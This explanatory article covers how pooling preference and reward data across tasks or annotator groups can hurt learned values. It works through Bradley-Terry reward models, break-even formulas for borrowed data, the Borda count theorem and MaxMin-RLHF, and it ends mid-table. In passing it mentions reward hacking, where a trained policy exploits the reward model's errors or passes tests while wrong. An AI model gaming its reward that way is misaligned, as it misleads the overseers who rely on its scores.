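# When pooling feedback data from many tasks makes learned values worse

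## Feedback data, learned values and what pooling means

Developers of AI systems usually teach a system what to value by collecting feedback on its behaviour and training it to earn better feedback, rather than by writing those values down in full. Pooling means training one model on feedback from several tasks, domains or groups of people. This often helps, but sometimes the pooled model does worse on a task than a model trained on that task's data alone. Machine-learning researchers call this negative transfer.

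### Comparisons, ratings and automatic checks

The most common form of human feedback on language models is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the one the annotator preferred. Comparisons are popular because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make this point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats training on feedback as a kind of voting. Annotators can also rate answers, rank them, criticise them or write better ones.

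Much of that other feedback also ends up as pairs. If one answer gets 5 out of 5 and another gets 2, the usual practice is to record only that the first was preferred, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Meta's Llama 2 team used the size of such gaps in training, but the Llama 3 team stopped after seeing diminishing gains. Rankings are also split into pairs, so an annotator who ranks nine answers produces 36 of them.

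A preference label records a person's or system's judgement, which may be hurried or wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is false. Labels can also come from other AI systems and automatic verifiers, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists among the sources.

An automatic check can also supply the reward directly, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares ways to train one language model in five domains, has typical examples. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass unit tests. An answer to a prompt with several instructions (a length limit, a required keyword) earns 1 only if it satisfies all of them. The paper says such rewards eliminate both subjective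 bias and reward hacking, meaning high scores won by exploiting the scorer. They do remove the annotator, whose judgment could be disputed, but the claim about reward hacking is too strong, since a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model turns preference pairs into something a training procedure can use on new answers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores r(A) and r(B):

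P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of 0.82. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. A score therefore means little on its own, and two reward models trained separately may use different scales.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed label. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. Labels that the model gave a low probability therefore change the scores most.

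If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A and 40 prefer B, the best-fitting score difference is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. It would be the same whether everyone weakly preferred A and sometimes chose B by mistake, or two groups held firm and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues write that the standard method treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth. *From Approximation to Emergence* defends the formula as a simple training objective that should not be expected to capture every source of variation.

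### How a score or a check trains a policy

The policy is the system that acts or writes answers. Lambert uses the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. It measures the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many trials, training makes the rewarded choices more frequent, and the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold.

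For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room temperature and the whole answer to the switch. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model or an automatic check scores each one. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over many batches of prompts. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained too hard to raise its score will learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

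### Three things called learned values

The phrase "learned values" covers three different objects, and pooling enters each of them in a different way.

A value function estimates the total future reward that follows from a situation or an action. For the thermostat, a room at 69°F has a higher value than a room at 55°F, because the thermostat will go some time without reward in the cold room. A reward model, by contrast, scores a finished answer. Some training algorithms for language models learn a value function alongside the policy. Others don't, including the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. Developers pool data when they fit one value function to experience from several tasks, as robotics researchers do when robots share recorded data.

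Learned values can also be the scores that a reward model gives. Here pooling means merging preference datasets. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model on each of several common datasets and tested it on the rest. Training on one source could lower accuracy on the others. Training on harmlessness comparisons also shifted the scores one way, while training on helpfulness, summaries or web-based answers shifted them another.

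The last is the trained system's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do. Pooling can occur here even when every domain keeps its own reward. In *CARE-RL* (2026), one policy trains on mathematics with answer matching, on instruction following with a rule-based check and on general chat with a reward model. The domains share only the policy's parameters, but that is enough for them to interfere. *When Domains Interact* (2026) adds that standard GRPO assumes a single domain, while rewards from several domains may encode different objectives.

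Accurate reward scores can still produce a model with poor dispositions. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the ideal policy under the usual training objective. In that policy, the odds of answer A against answer B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(β × score difference), where β measures how hard training pushes towards reward. For the 60–40 split above, the score difference is 0.41, so with β set to 10 the odds grow about 58-fold. A model that gave A and B equally often before training would then choose A about 98% of the time, although 40% of the annotators preferred B. An experiment that measures only the reward model's accuracy would not detect this.

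### Why developers pool anyway

Labels are scarce and expensive. Lambert writes that open research groups could not afford preference-data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. This motive for pooling data is older than language models. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020), by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, lists annotation cost and privacy among the reasons for borrowing data from related domains.

Developers also want to serve a single model. Some recent training recipes train a specialist for each domain, then train one final model to imitate all the specialists. By Lambert's count, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each draw on more than ten specialists and Kimi K3 on nine. These recipes combine the domains later in training, but one set of parameters still has to hold every skill.

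Another reason to pool feedback is that feedback on one task may improve performance on another, a benefit developers would lose by keeping every dataset separate. The evidence for this is fairly good. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone scored 58.46 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the model trained on science alone scored 53.79. Training on instruction following alone raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 56.04 to 67.81.

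### Measuring negative transfer

The measure is the pooled model's score on a task's test minus the score of the single-task baseline, the model trained only on that task's data. A negative result is negative transfer. Some papers reverse the sign. Zhang and colleagues subtract errors instead of scores, so a positive gap is the bad outcome. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues, 2022) expresses the difference as a percentage of the baseline's loss. If a translation model has a test loss of 2.00 when trained on one language pair and 2.10 when trained on many, the interference is −5%.

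The difficulty is choosing the baseline. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) warns against comparing a pooled model with the best conceivable method that uses only the target data. The survey's definition therefore compares the same algorithm with and without the borrowed data, so that the benefit of a better algorithm isn't mistaken for an effect of the data. Whether pooling hurts also depends on how much target data there is. With no labelled examples of the target task, the baseline is little better than guessing, and almost any borrowed data will help. The baseline is much stronger when there are plenty of labels, so a pooled model can more easily fall short of it. This is why the mathematical arguments focus on finding a break-even point.

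Compute also matters, and *To Mix or To Merge* shows how much. All its models started from the same 4-billion-parameter language model, after the same supervised training. Each specialist then had 400 steps of reinforcement learning in its own domain, while the pooled model had 1,000 steps on a mix of all five domains. The last column below shows a different baseline, a single model merged from five specialists trained for only 200 steps each.

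| Test | Specialist in that domain | Pooled model | Difference | Merged from short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | 77.66 | 81.20 | +3.54 | 71.79 |
| Mathematics: AIME 2025 | 70.42 | 73.39 | +2.97 | 67.98 |
| Coding: LiveCodeBench v5 | 65.00 | 63.21 | −1.79 | 59.05 |
| Coding: LiveCodeBench v6 | 58.86 | 56.57 | −2.29 | 54.14 |
| Science: Humanity's Last Exam | 6.26 | 7.18 | +0.92 | 6.26 |
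| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 53.79 | 53.62 | −0.17 | 53.19 |
| Instructions: IFEval | 90.94 | 93.53 | +2.59 | 91.31 |
| Instructions: IFBench | 59.52 | 61.22 | +1.70 | 53.44 |
| Tool use: BFCL v3 | 59.14 | 60.74 | +1.60 | 56.14 |
| Average | 60.18 | 61.18 | +1.0 | 57.03 |

The pooled model did worse at coding than the specialists. The v6 result is based on one attempt per problem and could be noise, but the v5 result is based on eight, and the pooled model did worse there too. The pooled model beat the merged model, which had about the same total training, on all nine tests, including coding.

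Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of pooling. Coding supplied about 22% of the mixed training prompts, so the pooled model had roughly 220 steps' worth of coding training, compared with the specialist's 400. Some of the coding loss may therefore come from less coding training rather than harm from the other domains. The merged model is also at a disadvantage because merging can damage skills that a lone specialist would have kept. Whether equal target data or equal compute matters more depends on the developer's decision. The first comparison is more relevant to a developer who needs the best possible coding model, while one who has to cover five domains on a fixed budget would learn more from the second.

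In the bottom row, pooling raised the average score by a point but lowered the scores on both coding tests by about two points. Reporting only the average would have hidden those losses. An average can also hide losses within a single test. On AIME 2025, pooling raised the success rate on one problem from 5% to 55% and lowered it on another from 81% to 58%.

A domain that does well under pooling in one study may do worse in another. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained another 4-billion-parameter model of the same family on four domains, separately and together. The pooled model did clearly worse than the single-domain models in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and was behind by less in code. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the table, which suggests that the training recipe matters at least as much as the choice of domains.

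### Four possible causes

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for results like these. Labels may conflict, so that the same answer counts as good in one dataset and bad in another. Distributions may not match, because the borrowed data covers different prompts, situations or behaviour from those that will come up in the target task. Datasets may differ in size, and the largest can dominate because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, plain mixing weights each dataset by its share of the examples. Finally, the model may have too little capacity for all the tasks, or its gradients may conflict, so that the parameter change that helps one task harms another.

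These explanations overlap, and separating them takes controlled experiments like those Shaham and colleagues ran on translation. When one language pair had 15 million sentence pairs, a fifth of all the training data, they saw severe interference in models of 11 million and 44 million parameters, none at 176 million, and a clear benefit from pooling at about 705 million. Similarity between the languages mattered surprisingly little once the target language had enough data. However, translation models learn from reference texts, and two reference translations seldom contradict each other as two annotators' preferences can. A larger model can fit more languages, but it cannot give an answer a single score that satisfies both an annotator who likes it and one who doesn't.

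## Mathematical arguments about borrowing data from other tasks

Borrowed examples reduce random error, but differences between the tasks can introduce systematic error. Negative transfer occurs when those differences add more error than the extra examples remove. When only a single average is being learned, a few lines of algebra give the exact point where the two effects balance.

### Estimating one average

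Suppose a developer wants to know the average rating people would give a system's answers on one task, and has n₁ ratings from that task. Each rating equals the true average plus random noise with variance s². The developer also has n₂ equally noisy ratings from another task, whose true average differs by D.

With the target task's ratings alone, the expected squared error is s²/n₁. Averaging all the ratings together reduces the noise to s²/(n₁ + n₂). But a share n₂/(n₁ + n₂) of the ratings is off by D, and this shifts the estimate by the same share of D. Squared error is the noise plus the square of the shift:

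pooled error = s²/(n₁ + n₂) + D² × n₂²/(n₁ + n₂)²

Pooling helps if this is less than s²/n₁. Subtracting s²/(n₁ + n₂) from both sides gives

D² × n₂²/(n₁ + n₂)² < s² × n₂/(n₁(n₁ + n₂))

and dividing by the fraction that multiplies D² leaves the break-even condition:

D² < s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 100 target ratings, 900 borrowed ones and a noise variance of 1, the right-hand side is 0.0111. Pooling therefore helps only if D is below about 0.105, roughly a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise in a single rating.

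The developer doesn't have to count every rating equally. Another option is to average the two tasks' means, with a weight w on the borrowed mean. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, derive the weight with the lowest expected error:

w = (s²/n₁) / (s²/n₁ + s²/n₂ + D²)

The table applies these formulas to the same 100 and 900 ratings.

| D | Error, target only | Error, pooled | Best weight on borrowed mean | Error, best weight |
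|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.90 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 | 0.73 | 0.0027 |
| 0.105 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.45 | 0.0055 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0334 | 0.20 | 0.0080 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.2035 | 0.04 | 0.0096 |

At D = 0.2, plain pooling more than triples the error, but the same borrowed data reduces the error by a fifth when weighted correctly. In this simple setting, negative transfer always results from bad weighting.

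The gain is still modest. At D = 0.2, the 900 borrowed ratings are worth about 24 extra target ratings, and an unlimited supply would be worth s²/D² = 25. That limit is the same however many target ratings the developer already has, so it matters with 100 but hardly at all with 10,000, which is why Chen and colleagues call the benefit a small-sample phenomenon. Plain pooling also becomes riskier as target data grows. With 10,000 target ratings and unlimited borrowed ones, the break-even D is only 0.01.

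### Choosing a weight without knowing D

The best weight depends on D, which the developer has to estimate. The natural estimate is the difference between the two sample means. Its standard error, the square root of s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), equals the break-even value of D. In the example, the developer has to judge whether D is above or below 0.105 using an estimate that is typically off by the same amount. If the true D is 0.2, estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.4 would be unsurprising. More borrowed ratings would barely reduce this error, because the 100 target ratings alone keep it at 0.1 or more.

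Chen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the weight in simulations with 100 target observations and 1,000 borrowed ones. Among the rules that used the data to decide, the familiar one of pooling unless a test finds that the two means differ significantly had the largest worst-case error, and putting the estimated D into the formula had the smallest. But every rule did worse than ignoring the borrowed data at some values of D, and a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein implies that no rule can avoid this when there is only one average to estimate.

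The result changes when there are more parameters to estimate. For linear regression with at least five coefficients and a modest amount of data, Chen and colleagues prove that pooling with a weight chosen from the data can give a lower total error over all coefficients than the target-only estimate, at every value of D. The gain is largest when the tasks are nearly alike. The estimates of some individual coefficients can still get worse.

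Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they combine a small randomised trial with a large but possibly biased set of health records. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, construct an estimator that comes close to the best achievable worst-case error even when the bias is unknown. They also prove that, in general, no method gives confidence intervals that are short when the bias is small and still valid when it is large. A developer could therefore benefit from borrowed feedback without being able to show, from the same data, how accurate the result is.

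A partial solution is to hold back some target data as a check. *When to Transfer* (2025) does this for linear models, using a small validation set to select chunks of source data. But the validation labels come from the same scarce target data, so the check is noisy.

### A general bound for two datasets

A reward model has to judge answers it has never seen, so its developer needs a result about prediction as well as averages. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a classifier that assigns one of two labels, trained to minimise α × (error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (error on source examples). With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error on the target task is at most

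E + 4RS + 2(1 − α) × (½V + 4T + λ)

Here R, S and T stand for three square roots:

R = √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β))

S = √(2 × (log(8/δ) + d log(2m + 2))/m)

T = √((log(8/δ) + 2d log(2m′))/m′)

The table explains the other symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Lowest target error that any classifier of the chosen type can reach |
| α | Weight on target data in training |
| β | Target task's share of the labelled examples |
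| m | Number of labelled examples from both tasks |
| d | VC dimension: the largest number of examples that this type of classifier can label in every possible way, a measure of flexibility |
| δ | Probability that the guarantee fails |
| V | Measured difference between the two tasks' inputs |
| m′ | Number of unlabelled examples from each task used to measure V |
| λ | Combined error, source plus target, of the single classifier that does best on both |

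The term 4RS accounts for having few labels. It is smallest when α equals β, which is when every example counts equally. The term multiplied by 1 − α accounts for the difference between the tasks, and it disappears when the developer uses only target data. This is the same trade-off between noise and bias as in the example of the averages.

V depends only on the inputs. Any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. V is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all such pairs of classifiers. The term 4T accounts for the error in estimating V from a finite sample.

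Conflicting labels increase λ. Suppose two preference datasets contain the same prompts and answers but give opposite labels on 30% of them. The inputs are identical, so V is zero. But any classifier must be wrong about each disputed item in one of the datasets, so λ is at least 0.30. A developer who compared only the prompts would conclude that the datasets matched perfectly. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating λ requires labels from the target task, and that with enough of those there would be no need to borrow data from other tasks.

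The bound also gives a best value of α. If A is the total difference between the tasks (everything in the final bracket), the bound is lowest with no source data once there are more than about d/A² target examples. For d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, Ben-David and colleagues put this threshold at about 3,130 target examples. Below it, the best α lies between weighting all examples equally and using target data alone. With 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples, their formula gives the target data 27% of the weight, compared with 9% under plain pooling.

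They conclude that any source data is harmful above the threshold. That is true of the bound but not necessarily of the error. In the example of the averages, a small weight w on borrowed data adds a squared bias of only w²D², while the noise falls roughly in proportion to w, so a little borrowing always reduces the error. In the bound, however, the bias penalty rises in proportion to w. The paper also describes a second threshold, below which a source dataset is too small to be worth using, but its formula has no such threshold. With fewer than 3,130 target examples, the best weight on source data is always above zero, though tiny when source data is scarce.

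Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory by training classifiers to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as the sources. The values of α that minimised a simplified version of the bound also gave low test error, and the best α rose as they added target data. But they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful error rates, and they left λ out on the assumption that it was small. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, since "excellent" is praise for a coat or a book, but it is much less safe for preferences about tone, length or caution.

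### Shared representations and model capacity

Neural networks trained on several tasks usually share most of their parameters. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analyse a simple version in which all tasks share one module and each has its own output layer. The module's capacity is the number of separate features it can pass on. For linear tasks, they prove that a module with at least as many features as there are tasks can reproduce every single-task solution exactly, so the tasks neither help nor harm one another. When capacity is smaller, sharing begins to affect the solutions, and if it is too small the tasks interfere.

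Whether sharing data helps depends on the inputs as well as the correct answers. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, the target and source tasks had nearly the same correct rule (a cosine similarity of 0.96). Source data helped when its inputs varied in the same directions as the target's, but when they varied in other directions, it hurt until there was a lot of it. Their theorem gives an amount of source data that guarantees a good result, but if the two rules differ at all, some error remains however much more is added, as with the averages.

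According to *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026), the information that a shared representation carries about each task's labels, added up over the tasks, can't exceed the representation's capacity plus the overlap between the labels. Ten tasks that need two bits each therefore require a capacity of at least 20 bits if they are unrelated, or at least 15 if their labels overlap by five bits. Adding unrelated tasks to a representation of fixed size must eventually make some task worse, whatever the training method.

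Khan also derives that splitting tasks into groups, each with its own share of the capacity, is better than sharing everything if it reduces interference by more than the useful overlap lost between groups. Khan tested this on a small language model with twelve emotion labels as the tasks. The trainable parts were low-rank adapters, small add-ons whose capacity depends on a number called the rank. At a total rank of 8, one shared adapter scored 0.708 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, and grouped adapters scored 0.821. But raising the shared adapter's rank to 32 lowered its score to 0.682. A higher rank should have eased a simple shortage of capacity, so the training procedure was probably also at fault. On eight more varied language tasks, grouping raised the score only slightly, from 0.712 to 0.723.

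### What a larger model can fix

Capacity also affects how well a model learns rare tasks in a pool. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) prove that when a model with room for N features is trained on a mixture of tasks with separate outputs, the best such model keeps the N features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task. A feature with an importance of 1 in a task that makes up 1% of the data has a utility of 0.01, while a minor feature with an importance of 0.03 in a task that makes up half the data has a utility of 0.015. A model with room for only one of them will keep the minor feature, but a wider model can keep both.

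Width also affects how well a model retains rare tasks during training. Once a large model has learned the common tasks, their gradients are weak and no longer overwrite what it has learned about rare ones. In a small model, the common tasks keep erasing that learning between rare examples. Huang and colleagues tested this by training language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two artificial tasks mixed in at controlled rates. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradients from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction needed to learn the artificial task, while in the 1-billion-parameter model the overlap was close to zero.

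The proofs assume that each task uses different features and has its own output, so they don't cover labels that contradict each other. Suppose 900 labels from one task mark the short answer to a prompt as better, 100 labels from another mark the long one as better, and the input doesn't identify the task. The best-fitting probability for the short answer is then 0.9 at any model size. The model gets the smaller task's preference wrong, though a model trained on that task alone would have got it right. Adding the task to the input helps, because the model can then use extra capacity to fit the two preferences separately.

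### Preference data from several sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas directly to preferences. A policy learns over K rounds, and in each round M sources compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The sources imitate an ideal judge imperfectly. Each source's preference probabilities can deviate from the judge's by at most ω in total over all rounds. The paper measures failure by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy.

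Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where imperfect labels could do the most damage, and its regret grows roughly as √(K/M) + ω. They prove that no algorithm can do much better. They also construct a case in which treating all labels as correct gives regret of about ω√K. With 10,000 rounds, 25 sources and ω = 20, ignoring constants, careful weighting gives regret of about 40, while naive pooling can reach 2,000 in the worst case. The guarantee weakens when disagreement is permanent. A source that is off by 0.05 in every round has a total deviation of 500 after 10,000 rounds, and the total keeps growing with K.

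Adding sources helps with some differences between tasks but not others. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) studies random differences. It finds that, in a linear setting, borrowing from three pretrained models can tolerate up to five times as much noise as borrowing from one before it stops helping.

Systematic differences are harder to handle. *Transfer Learning for Contextual Joint Assortment-Pricing under Cross-Market Heterogeneity* (2026) covers a seller who learns customers' tastes in a target market partly from data on H other markets. The target market differs from the others in s₀ of the d taste parameters. The unavoidable loss is proportional to √((d − s₀)/(1 + H)) + s₀, so data from other markets reduces only the first term, which comes from the shared tastes. If 2 of 20 parameters differ, adding eight markets cuts the first term from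 4.2 to 1.4, but the second stays at 2 however many markets the seller adds.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives an error bound for reward models trained on many raters. If the group of raters is fixed, part of the bound remains no matter how many labels each rater gives. The bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person.

Some experimental evidence suggests that borrowing matters less as target data grows. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of inferring rewards from recorded decisions, with between 100 and 10,000 decisions per task. The best method modeled each task's reward as its own mixture of a few shared components. Its advantage was largest with little data, and in one of three domains separate models did nearly as well at 10,000 decisions. Naive pooling performed poorly throughout.

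### Assumptions that fail for large language models

The thresholds don't carry over to large models. For a reward model with a VC dimension of a billion and the same A of 0.715, Ben-David and colleagues' rule would favour borrowing until the developer had about 2 billion target examples. No preference dataset is that large, so the rule would always favour borrowing, which can't be right because researchers have measured losses from borrowing.

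The theory also mostly assumes a learner that starts from nothing. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before it sees any feedback, so it may need fewer target labels. Borrowed data would then have less noise to remove, and the true break-even difference would probably be smaller than the formula for averages suggests.

Ben-David and colleagues assume independent examples from fixed distributions. But developers often collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, so the data changes as the policy does. Shi and colleagues allow for this, but they assume a single ideal judge and a known formula linking rewards to preferences. Wu and colleagues give every task its own output, as do Huang and colleagues, while a standard reward model uses one output to score all tasks.

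Squared error is also an unreliable measure of how well a reward model will rank answers. The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, so adding 0.2 to every answer's score doesn't change any comparison, but adding 0.2 to just one answer's score can reverse a ranking if the true gap is 0.1. For comparisons, D should therefore measure how much the gap between two answers' scores differs between tasks, which can vary by prompt.

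## Mathematical arguments about one score for people who disagree

Preference data usually leaves out facts that influenced the labels, such as who the annotator was, or whether annotators were told to prefer helpful answers or harmless ones. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such facts hidden context. A reward model trained on the merged labels gives each answer a single score, so training has to resolve the disagreements among them. The paper proves that it does this by the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

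### The Borda theorem

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen other answer. The theorem is that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda score if there are unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

The proof starts with training, which adjusts each answer's score until no further change would improve the fit. At that point, an answer's predicted win rates against all its opponents add up to the same total as its actual win rates, even if individual predictions are wrong. If a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie, every answer faces the same opponents, so a higher score always gives a higher predicted total. The answer with the higher actual total must therefore have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind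 this proof to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank A over B over C, and the other 40 rank B over C over A. An option's Borda score here is the average share of annotators who prefer it to each of the other options. A scores 0.6, the average of 0.6 (against B) and 0.6 (against C). B scores 0.7, the average of 0.4 (against A) and 1.0 (against C). C scores 0.2, the average of 0.4 (against A) and 0 (against B). B has the highest score, although 60% of the annotators prefer A to B.

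The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The table compares the model's predictions with the actual shares.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce all three shares. The best-fitting scores predict shares for A against B and C that add up to 120%, as the actual shares do, but they predict the wrong winner between A and B.

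### How the choice of answers changes the ranking

If the developer never samples C, annotators compare only A and B, and A comes first with 60%. Including C puts B ahead of A, even though no annotator has changed their mind and all of them consider C worse than B.

The theorem also holds, with a weighted Borda score, when the developer samples some answers more often than others. If A and B are equally common in the sample, B ranks first when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A ranks first when C makes up less. The learned values therefore depend on which models wrote the answers as well as on what people want, so two datasets from identical annotators could produce reward models that rank A and B differently.

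Language models make this worse because they often give the same answer in different words. Each paraphrase of C counts as another opponent that B always beats, which raises B's score. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies nearest to it, so answers close to many others count for less. The developer still has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

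The ranking also depends on how a developer prepares the labels. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the example, A then beats both other answers and comes first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. It follows majority preferences, but it treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote.

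### The argument over Borda as a rule

The main argument for Borda is that it favours answers few people object to. In the example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40 people. A developer who has to give everybody the same answer could reasonably prefer B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda gives the same ranking as average satisfaction if people's deviations from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. That condition is plausible when disagreement comes from carelessness or mood, but much less plausible when one answer divides people and another doesn't.

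Critics argue that broad acceptability rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists three further dangers: a dissatisfied majority, the loss of rare but important preferences, and annotators who label strategically.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the loss of minority interests with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose leaving it out benefits 80 customers by 1 unit each and harms the other 20 by 10 units each. The customers lose 120 units overall, but the comparisons favour leaving it out by four to one. A majority vote would also leave it out, so the example is an argument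 against using comparisons alone rather than against Borda in particular.

Another of their examples does count against Borda in particular. Answer A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. Borda ranks B first, even though A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C) and a majority prefers A to each of the others.

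This happens because Borda uses only each person's ranking, so a person who finds A slightly better than B affects the scores as much as a person who finds A vastly better. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can also be a safeguard, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Strategic labelling is easy in the 60–40 example. If 21 of the 60 annotators who prefer A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.595 and A wins. To plan this, the annotators need to know how the developer combines the labels and which answers are close rivals. Paid annotators seldom know this, but organised users who rate a public chatbot might.

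Some researchers reply that the theorem describes real training poorly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that standard training does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Many datasets have one label per pair. But a reward model generalises between similar answers, so single labels on many similar pairs could still add up to a split vote.

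Real training can lack some of Borda's desirable properties. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and researchers often describe it as a form of Borda voting. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) show that the resemblance is incomplete when the starting model affects the result. DPO can then violate positive involvement, the rule that adding annotators who rank an answer first should never make that answer less likely. The standard probabilistic version of Borda always obeys this rule.

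Training also can't set each answer's score independently, because all the scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first, which true Borda voting never does. This can happen because fitting the many other comparisons can take priority over fitting the unanimous one.

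### The impossibility result in MaxMin-RLHF

The Borda theorem concerns the ranking for the whole population. *MaxMin-RLHF*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), examines how far the pooled reward is from what each group wants. It assumes unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry formula, and rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features.

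Pooled training aims at the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. With two groups, the distance between this average and one group's own preferences is

(1 − η) × ε

where η is the group's share of the data and ε is the distance between the two groups. In the 60–40 example, the groups disagree completely about A and B, so ε is 1. The pooled share that prefers A is 0.6. The true share is 1 in the larger group and 0 in the smaller one, so the pooled figure is off by 0.4 for the majority and by 0.6 for the minority.

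Chakraborty and colleagues turn this into a bound on the reward model. The distance between its parameters and those that would suit the group is at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where D is the largest size that an answer's features can have. With three or more groups, ε measures how much further the group is from some other group than any third group is, and the bound applies only if this is positive. The result carries over to the policy. By the group's own standard, the pooled policy falls short of a policy trained for that group by an amount at least proportional to the square of the difference in rewards. A small group with unusual preferences has the largest guaranteed loss.

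Chakraborty and colleagues prove that one pooled reward can't match the separate rewards of groups that differ. They call this an impossibility result, which is too strong a name, because they don't prove that a single policy must serve some group badly, and their own remedy is a single policy. They start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's labels. They then train each model on its own annotators' labels, and repeat the two steps until the groups settle. Finally, they train one policy to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. This method requires a record of which labels came from the same person. It also gives a tiny group as much influence as a large one, which not everyone would consider fair.

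They tested this by having GPT-4 imitate two groups of users with different tastes, then training a single reward model on mixtures of the groups' labels. The last column below shows the average accuracy across the two groups, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
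| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
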